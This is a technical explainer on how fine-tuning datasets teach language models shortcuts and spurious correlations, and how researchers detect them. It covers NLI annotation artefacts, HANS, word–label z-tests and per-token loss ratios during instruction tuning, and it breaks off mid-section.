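# Dataset biases and shortcut learning in language-model fine-tuning: how they are detected and how they affect general ability

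## What can a model learn from a fine-tuning dataset besides the intended skill?

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering customers or writing code. The model learns the intended skill, but it also learns accidental patterns in the dataset, such as a phrase that always precedes a certain kind of answer or a tone that the writers used for only one topic. A rule based on such a pattern is called a shortcut, and it works on the training data and similar data but fails elsewhere. Some researchers suspect that these patterns help explain why fine-tuned models can get worse at tasks the dataset didn't cover, such as arithmetic or following an unfamiliar instruction.

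### From base model to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model goes through a very large collection of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text without necessarily answering anything. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a fine-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a gambling law, along with scraps of web-page clutter. Tülu 3 405B, the fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms,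 then stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, explains that developers usually compute the training signal over the response tokens only, with the prompt as context. The model is then not trained to predict the prompt, but it can learn shortcuts that use anything in the prompt, including its tone or layout, to predict the response.

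Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour responses like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks the answer, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), summarises what the methods teach as form, taste and judgment.

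Developers often chain these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Each run starts from a model called its parent. The parent of the SFT run is a base model, while the parent of the preference-tuning run has already been through SFT.

Any of these runs can update every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the addition has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. *Large Language Models*, a survey for engineers (Türkoğlu 2026), describes a variant called QLoRA that also stores the fixed weights at lower numerical precision and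 so needs less memory.

### Measuring what the model has learned

Token-level loss measures how badly the model predicted one token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln p

A token predicted with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one predicted with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up, and lowering their sum is the same as making the whole response more probable. Because of the logarithm, badly predicted tokens make up a large share of the total. One token at probability 0.01 contributes as much as six or seven at 0.5, so any cue that can predict a badly predicted token, accidental or not, greatly reduces the loss.

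Developers normally set aside some examples from the same source as the training data and don't train on them. The loss on these examples is the held-out loss. If training loss and held-out loss both fall, the model has learned something that carries over to examples it was not trained on, but this may not be the intended skill.

### One dataset, three lessons

A developer might have 1,000 customer-service exchanges, 200 about refunds and the rest about other matters, such as deliveries and passwords. By chance, every customer who wanted a refund wrote formally ("I should be grateful if you would return the sum"), and everyone else wrote casually. The company's replies to refund requests all begin with the word "Refund". The developer randomly picks 900 exchanges for fine-tuning and holds out the other 100.

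The intended skill is to work out what the customer wants and reply according to company policy. Learning it lowers the loss on both the 900 exchanges and the 100, and also helps the model answer future customers.

The model can also learn that a formal message calls for a refund reply. Suppose the parent model gives the opening word "Refund" a probability of 0.01 after a formal message, and fine-tuning raises that to 0.5. The loss on that token drops from 4.6 to 0.69. Roughly twenty of the held-out exchanges also concern refunds and come from customers who wrote formally, so the loss drops there by about the same amount. This rule is a dataset-wide bias, an accidental pattern shared by many examples. Because learning it lowers both training and held-out loss, those two figures can't distinguish it from competence at the intended skill.

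Suppose one refund reply quotes a courier reference, 48213, that appears nowhere in the customer's message. The model can predict that number only by memorising it, which means learning a detail of a single training example. This doesn't help it predict the held-out replies, which contain other numbers, and may make its predictions worse. If the model assigns more probability to 48213 and the probability of the correct reference falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

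Limited capacity is unlikely to stop a model from memorizing a small fine-tuning dataset. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models from scratch and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter model could store about 450 megabytes, while a thousand short exchanges take up perhaps one megabyte.

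Morris and colleagues distinguish memorisation from generalisation slightly differently. They define "unintended memorization" as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that generated the data. The formality rule therefore counts as generalisation if that process is this company's inbox in one particular month, but as unintended memorization if it is customer correspondence in general. Their experiments on real text used a larger model trained on much more data as the reference, which corresponds to the broader definition of the process. In a given study, "memorisation" can therefore refer to a regularity that runs through a whole dataset, depending on the comparison used to measure it.

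Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that a coding dataset with unusually formal prompts may teach a model that formal language signals a request for code.

### Which test catches which

To expose the formality rule, the developer needs a test set that breaks the training data's link between tone and topic, with casual refund requests and formal questions about passwords. A model that relies on the rule will miss the casual requests and offer refunds to people who have forgotten their passwords.

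| What the model has learned | Loss on training examples | Loss on a random held-out split | Result on a test set that separates tone from topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended skill: answer the customer's request | Falls | Falls | Good |
| Dataset-wide bias: a formal message means a refund | Falls | Falls | Poor |
| Memorised detail: courier reference 48213 | Falls | Does not fall, may rise | No benefit |

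The table follows a scheme from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the rules that fit a training set by the test data they also work on. Overfitted rules fail on a random test split. Shortcuts pass the random split but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, and the intended solution passes both tests. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance accuracy when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

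In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether BERT, a standard language model of the time, learned the personal style of the people paid to write its training examples. They compared a random split, which puts every writer's examples in both the training and test sets, with a split whose test questions came from writers absent from the training set. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy on five groups of unseen writers was between 12 and 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Results on two other datasets were mixed, with a drop in about half the cases.

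A drop like this could also mean that the unseen writers had set harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between a tenth and a third of each writer's test questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. If those questions had simply been harder, a few examples from the same writer would not have helped so much. On the third dataset, which was far larger and drew on 380 writers, the extra examples made little difference, so difficulty probably explains most of the variation there.

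Both kinds of test can miss problems. A random split understates memorisation if near-copies of the same exchange appear in both the training and test sets. A differently built test set reveals only the biases that its builder thought to break. For example, one that varied the length of the customers' messages but not their tone would fail to expose the formality rule.

### Artefacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

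Researchers use several overlapping terms for these unintended patterns. One is "dataset artefact", an unintended correlation between inputs and outputs in the data, which typically enters while people collect or label the examples (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023, *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*). *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists common forms. Certain words may occur mostly with certain labels, as negations did for the classifiers that much of the early work studied. Answers may sit in a predictable position, or the question may share many words with the passage that answers it. Writing style may also correlate with the label, as it did in the formal refund requests.

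*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, defines a spurious correlation as a link between the desired output and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. The definition applies to correlations of any strength, so the link between formality and refunds in the invented dataset is spurious even though it is perfect. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by the model, that performs well on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. A model may use none of the artefacts in its training data, so finding one there is not by itself evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

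The survey also distinguishes correlations by origin. Some come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Others exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. If people write more formally when they ask for money, a new batch of messages from another company will contain the same correlation, and a model that relies on it will pass the test again. To catch this, the developer has to deliberately include test messages that break the correlation.

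Whether using a correlation is an error depends on the intended task. A system that identifies birds by their surroundings is taking a shortcut, but the same surroundings are relevant evidence for a system meant to identify the habitat. Similarly, tone might be a fair clue for a program that only guesses which department should open a message first, but relying on it is a fault in a program that has to answer the message. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The intention can be hard to state at all for open-ended assistants, whose developers seldom write down when each behaviour should apply.

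### General ability and how it falls

The formality rule harms customers who write to this company. Whether such rules also damage a model's general ability is a separate matter. General ability here means performance on tasks that the fine-tuning data did not target, and in practice researchers measure it with a handful of public benchmarks. Four recur in the literature:

- IFEval tests instruction-following with demands that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
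- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge across many academic and professional subjects.
- BIG-Bench is a large, varied collection of tasks, and studies mostly use BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its difficult reasoning problems.

Strong models now score much higher on these benchmarks. The largest Olmo model that Ettinger and colleagues report, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on IFEval, 89% on BIG-Bench Hard and 86% on MMLU. Much of the research on fine-tuning damage used weaker models, whose scores had more room to rise or fall. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b, a base model from 2023, scored 14% on GSM8K, 46% on MMLU and 39% on BIG-Bench Hard.

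An alignment tax is a loss of general ability that comes with training a model to follow instructions or behave well. Türkoğlu describes the best-known case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered its scores on some public language tests. Mixing pre-training text back into this training recovered much of the loss, but some abilities, including translation, stayed lower.

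The measured loss of general ability depends on which version of the model is used for comparison. Fu and colleagues report that scores decline in the later part of SFT, yet their fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b still reached 50% on MMLU, which was below its own earlier peak but four points above the base model.

Forgetting means that a fine-tuned model does worse than its parent at something the parent could do. Training may have erased the ability from the weights, or the model may still have the ability but no longer use it. A benchmark score cannot distinguish these two cases. If the customer-service model answers a formally worded arithmetic problem with a paragraph about refunds, it scores zero on that problem whether or not it can still add. Forgetting and low-quality training examples were among the standard explanations for the alignment tax when Fu and colleagues proposed dataset biases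 as a likelier cause, based partly on token-level losses late in training.

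## How were shortcuts found in language classifiers, and why does training learn them?

Researchers developed the standard tests for shortcuts mostly on classifiers, models that read a text and choose one label from a short list. A label is either right or wrong, so mistakes are easier to count than in an assistant's long answers. Much of the work used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. "Entailment" means that the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" that it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" that it does neither.

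### Answering without the premise

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined these hypotheses. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis replaced the woman and the two men with "at least three people", the neutral one gave the woman a motive (providing for her family), and the contradiction contained the word "not".

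If many workers used the same tricks, a classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have been right 34% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with premises from many genres, it scored 54% on the genres it had trained on and 52% on new ones, against about 35% for the most common label. The clues still worked in new genres, probably because the workers were following the same procedure.

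Some of the clues were single words. "Animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment, because workers had generalised from words like "dog" and "beach". "Sleeping" suggested contradiction, since it rules out almost any activity in a photo, and so did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue, as half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The instructions may have caused some of these habits, since their sample answer for a picture of two running dogs was "There are animals outdoors."

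The classifier was tested on held-out pairs, so these clues were biases across the dataset, not memorised details. Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which this classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. Three strong models of the time, which were given both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The overall scores had therefore overstated how well the models could do inference. Still, 70% is about twice what guessing would achieve, so the models had learned more than these clues. Some of the hard pairs may also have been difficult for other reasons.

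In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69%. On one dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 87%, above the best published result for a model that read both sentences (81%). On the remaining four datasets, it did no better than that baseline.

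The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset, but automatically built datasets also contained clues. One was built by replacing single words in sentences, which sometimes produced awkward hypotheses such as "That is the road the system works". The awkwardness suggests that the hypothesis isn't a valid paraphrase. Poliak and colleagues point out that a model might also use legitimate background knowledge, since a hypothesis that states a familiar fact is more likely to be true whatever the premise. When a model scores well without the premise, researchers therefore need to check what information it used.

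### When a partial-input test misses the problem

Models of this kind are called partial-input baselines because they are trained and tested on only part of each example. A high score is evidence of a problem in that part. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a dataset can still have problems when the score is low.

Researchers built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. B, F and D stood for different labels when the premise code was C or E. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so the codes didn't help a model that saw only one sentence. A model that saw both could use the codes to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

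Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial case in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which corrected about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Although a camera doesn't contradict crying, children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it. The model could exploit this regularity only by combining a word from the premise with one from the hypothesis.

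A small gap between a partial-input model and a full model can also be ambiguous. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset that people wrote over three rounds to fool existing models, a full RoBERTa model (an improved version of BERT) scored about 43% in each of the last two rounds, and a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 43% and 42%. The full model did well on older datasets after the same training, so the paper attributes the small gap to the difficulty of the test questions. A partial-input score is therefore most informative when the full model does well and the partial-input model does nearly as well.

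### HANS and the habit of matching words

Partial-input tests can't detect shortcuts that depend on comparing the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed three such rules in advance and built a test set, HANS, that included many cases where each would fail. All three rules predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats material from the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, the examples that fit these rules far outnumbered those that broke them:

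| Shortcut | What the rule treats as entailed | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
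| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts overlap, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence also has lexical overlap.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it doesn't, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, all four nearly always answered "entailment", so they were almost perfect where the rule worked but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. Guessing between entailment and non-entailment would have given 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap, but it got none of the simplest reversals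 right, such as whether "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge".

The models' errors went mostly in one direction, which is better evidence of a shortcut than a low average score. If the sentences were simply confusing, the errors would go in both directions, as they did for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, with 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. Three linguists averaged 97%.

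McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to the training data, equal to about 8% of MultiNLI. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. This suggests that BERT could learn a better rule, but the original data contained too little evidence for it. When the researchers withheld the passive sentences that were entailments but kept other passives that were not, BERT got every withheld case wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut, that passive premises never entail their hypotheses.

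### The argument test BERT seemed to pass

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) began with BERT's suspiciously good result on a task that presents a claim and a reason, then asks which of two further statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right connecting statement, called the warrant, is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. After training on only 1,210 examples, BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

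The word "not" partly predicted the answer. In 64% of the examples, it appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was correct in 61% of those cases. Niven and Kao retrained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for the whole 77%. That sum is suggestive, but the best of 20 runs is a noisy measure, and gains from separate experiments may not be additive.

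Niven and Kao found stronger evidence by redesigning the test set. For each example, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other statement became the correct one. For the negated claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct statement is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every word in the two statements now appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so a model can't find the right answer from those words alone. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

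On the examples BERT found easiest, it relied on the word "not" less than two weaker models did, and used other clues instead. More capable models can combine clues that are too subtle for a person to notice, which is one reason to search a dataset systematically.

### Counting words against labels

A dataset's developers can look for suspicious words before training anything. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that compares how often a word occurs with a label to how often it would if the two were unrelated:

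z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with the label in question, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. The denominator is the typical random variation in p, so z is the difference between p and p₀ in units of that variation.

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and a word occurs in 400 examples, 180 of which have the label "contradiction". Then p is 180/400, or 0.45, and p₀ is 0.333. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667/400), or about 0.0236, and z is 0.1167/0.0236, or about 4.95.

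That would be very strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing them all at an ordinary threshold would produce many false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off for z at about 4.96. The word in the example falls just short, but would pass if one more of its 400 occurrences were in a contradiction. At the same 45% share, a word that occurred 40 times would have a z of only 1.6, and one that occurred 4,000 times would have a z of 15.7.

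Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, which highlights rare words with strong associations, such as "nobody". The z-test also detects common words that are only slightly associated with one label. In SNLI, these included "for" and "to", associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", associated with entailment. To test whether a trained model had learned these weak associations, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs. The model's average probability for "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The gaps for the other two labels were 12.5 and 7.9 points. However, the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

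Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such a bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws on balanced examples but discards a fraction r of those that pair a certain word with one of two labels. The word then appears with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is two thirds if r is a half. A larger dataset leaves that share unchanged but makes the bias easier to detect. The number of flagged words also depends on the dataset. In *CKBP v2* (2023), a collection of everyday-knowledge statements, the test flagged only 83 of 3,852 words, and the dataset's creators judged those 83 too rare to matter much.

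### Is every telling word a shortcut?

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They include the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, because a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negative review. They accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews, and object only to treating that correlation as evidence that a model understands language.

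In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that this groups together very different words. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both predict praise in a set of restaurant reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Some reviewers may also dislike pizza, but few are likely to use "amazing" as a complaint. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore likely to fail on other datasets, much more so than one that relies on "amazing".

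Eisenstein makes the difference precise with a toy grammar that produces equal numbers of pizza and sushi reviews. A pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α is a number between −1 and 1 that controls the link between food and opinion. At α = 0.5, 75% of pizza reviews are positive. In another city, α might be −0.5, and only 25% would be. When α is zero, "pizza" doesn't help predict the opinion, but "delicious" still can because it expresses praise.

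The test can also miss words that matter. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "not", the word predicts nothing on its own and gets a z near zero, even though adding it to a sentence would reverse the opinion. Eisenstein shows that every word in the toy grammar is uninformative only if the two foods receive equal praise and negation is perfectly balanced, conditions that real text almost never meets. A large z therefore identifies a possible shortcut, and someone who understands the task has to decide whether the word should affect the label.

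*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely irrelevant features like "pizza" are less common in language tasks than features that affect the correct label but can't determine it alone. A model that ignored a feature of this second kind would also make mistakes. In the invented customer-service dataset, the z-test would flag both the word "refund", which is related to what the customer wants, and the phrase "I should be grateful", which isn't.

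### Why training prefers the easy feature

BERT's failure on HANS was puzzling because other studies had found that its internal representations encoded who did what to whom. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that which of two features a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the spurious one.

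They measured ease of extraction as minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values using a classifier that learns as it goes. The faster the classifier learns to detect the feature, the fewer bits the transmission takes.

In a synthetic experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to describe. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which took 0.3 kilobits, the network learned to use the 1 once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a 2 alone was not enough to classify a large share of the examples correctly. It did this even though it could learn to detect matches.

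Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in 20 datasets of artificial English sentences, using pre-trained models including BERT and GPT-2. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but cues like sentence length or tense also predicted the answer. The easier the grammatical rule was to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence a model needed before it used the rule.

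Pre-training can change which shortcuts a model takes. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well, then checked which one each version had adopted. Versions with enough pre-training preferred the grammatical rule, but learning to prefer it took far more text than learning to represent the grammatical feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' approach to reinforcement learning and found that it doesn't avoid the problem.

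These experiments measured which feature a model ended up using, but not when the model learned it. Du and colleagues review evidence that models tend to learn easy, fragile features early in fine-tuning. For example, reading-comprehension models learned to match words between the question and passage within the first few training steps, and this affected what they learned afterwards. They also cite evidence that longer fine-tuning can improve performance on differently built test sets, so a shortcut learned early isn't always permanent.

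### What happens once the shortcut works

Each training example changes the model in proportion to how wrong the model is about it. The classifier calculates a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. If p is the probability it gives the correct label, the error is 1 − p, and the loss is again −ln p. Training follows the slope of the loss, called the gradient, downhill. The gradient for the correct label's score is −(1 − p), so an example with an error of 0.5 pushes that score 50 times as hard as one with an error of 0.01.

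In a set of ten training examples with two possible labels, a shortcut might give the right answer for nine and the wrong answer for one. At first the model guesses, so its error on each example is 0.5. The nine examples together contribute 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 to the total error, and the exception contributes 0.5. Both the shortcut and the intended rule give the right answer for the nine, and the model is likely to learn whichever is easier to extract.

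Once the model relies confidently on the shortcut, the errors might be 0.01 on each of the nine examples and 0.99 on the exception. The nine examples now contribute only 0.09 in total, so they barely affect the model, even though they could have helped teach it the intended rule. If there were no exceptions, as in the invented refund dataset, almost nothing would push the model to replace the shortcut.

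The exception now contributes about eleven times as much gradient as the other nine together, but the model can reduce its error on it without learning the intended rule. It might memorise the exception or learn a second shortcut. MultiNLI made a second shortcut easy to learn, because 133 of its 261 examples that contradict the lexical-overlap rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could keep the overlap rule and add another one for negation.

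### An experiment in which imbalance helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a setting in which balanced data produced the worst results, although much advice on shortcuts recommends balancing the data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether the sum of a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, and they varied the share of training examples for which this gave the right answer.

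They tested each model on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong. A run counted as generalising if it got all of them right at any check during training. The table gives the number of successes in 30 runs, which differed only in their random starting point:

| Model | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | Right in 70% | Right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
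| One layer, two attention heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one attention head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

In the model with two layers and two attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the sequence), the share of successful runs rose from 0% to 77% as the shortcut became more reliable. In the smallest model, the share fell as the shortcut became more reliable.

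At 90%, the successful two-layer models first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the exceptions wrong. Later, sometimes after thousands of passes through the data, their accuracy on the exceptions rose to 100% while they still got the other examples right. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation, in which the examples that fit the shortcut stop producing much gradient once the model has solved them, and the exceptions then drive the model to reorganise. A two-layer model has room to build the true rule alongside the shortcut, while a one-layer model gets stuck.

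The gradient measurements fit this account but don't establish it. At the end of training with a 90% reliable shortcut, the gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as that from the other examples in the smallest model and 16.8 times as large in the largest. The smallest model never generalised, so a larger gradient from the exceptions is not enough for generalisation. A ratio near nine may mean only that training had settled, because if the total gradients from 90% of the data and the other 10% cancel out, the average gradient from the smaller group must be nine times as large. Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test whether they caused the change.

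The result also depends on details of the task and training. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, two-layer models generalised even with balanced data. In one version with three possible answers, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, made success less stable. The largest model still reached 100% at some point in 21 of 30 runs, but in 15 of those it later fell back towards the shortcut.

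Another reason not to expect the same effect in ordinary fine-tuning is that this shortcut may have helped the models learn part of the true rule. Working out whether one number is odd is a useful step towards working out whether a sum is odd, whereas noticing that a customer writes formally doesn't help a model understand the request. The models were also tiny and had no pre-training, and the researchers didn't compare training on imbalanced data with existing methods for removing shortcuts.

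### Do large models still take these shortcuts?

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger models with Shortcut Suite, a collection of inference problems built around six shortcuts. Three come from HANS, and the others are negation, irrelevant phrases in different positions, and writing style. OpenAI's GPT-4, without worked examples in its prompt, scored 86% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS examples where the shortcut fails, it scored 100% for lexical overlap, 80% for constituents and 74% for subsequences, far above the 2019 models.

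Negation still caused errors. When Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 54%, even though the right answer stayed the same. Some of this drop probably came from how odd the added text was, since phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", also lowered accuracy, to 67%.

Other models showed the old HANS pattern almost unchanged. Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters scored 96% on constituent examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and 1% where it didn't. Larger models weren't reliably better. With three worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75% on lexical-overlap examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the 13-billion version scored 49% and the 70-billion version scored 4%.

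Asking a model to reason step by step usually helped, but not on every test. With this instruction, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 94% on the difficult constituent cases but fell from 74% to 61% on the subsequence ones. Yuan and colleagues prompted the models without fine-tuning them, so these results can't link a shortcut to any particular training dataset.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. HANS has been public since 2019, and newer models may have trained on its examples, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. More recent work, including Murray and colleagues' 2026 study, audits released chat models on open-ended prompts, where the cue that triggers a shortcut may not be known in advance.

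## What does the loss on individual tokens show late in instruction tuning?

Fu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in instruction tuning by comparing how far a model's loss fell on examples it had trained on and on examples it hadn't, first for the whole dataset and then token by token. This comparison doesn't require guessing the shortcut in advance. To find a shortcut in a classifier, researchers usually had to guess what it was or count words against a short list of labels. Neither method suits instruction tuning, which is SFT on a wide range of requests and responses, because the responses run from single words to computer programs and nobody has a list of the habits their writers shared.

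### Nine portions for training, one for checking

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on TÜLU-V2-mix, a public collection of 326,154 examples from eleven sources. The largest source, ShareGPT, supplied 111,912 conversations between users and various chatbots. Nearly 100,000 examples came from older language-processing datasets, and about half of those examples included written-out reasoning. The rest included code, questions about scientific papers and general instructions, many with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers kept only the first exchange of each conversation and computed the loss on the response alone.

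They divided the examples at random into ten portions of about 32,600 each, trained on nine portions in turn and held out the tenth. After each portion, they measured how much the loss had fallen on the training set and on the held-out portion, and divided one by the other:

ratio = reduction in training loss / reduction in held-out loss

They reasoned that the held-out reduction reflects instruction-following ability that generalises, while the training reduction reflects that ability plus anything specific to the data. If everything the model learns carries over to new examples, the ratio is 1. It started at about 1 and rose to nearly 20.

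Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard also declined late in training. Fu and colleagues inferred that dataset biases had become the main reason the training loss was still falling, and that learning them damaged the model's knowledge and common sense. The timing is consistent with this, but many other things also change during training, including the learning rate and how far the weights are from their starting values. Scores also declined in a larger Llama 2 model and in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but the plot of the ratio covers only Llama-2-7b.

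### What a ratio of 20 can mean

A ratio can be high because the top number is large or because the bottom number is small. These invented figures show the difference:

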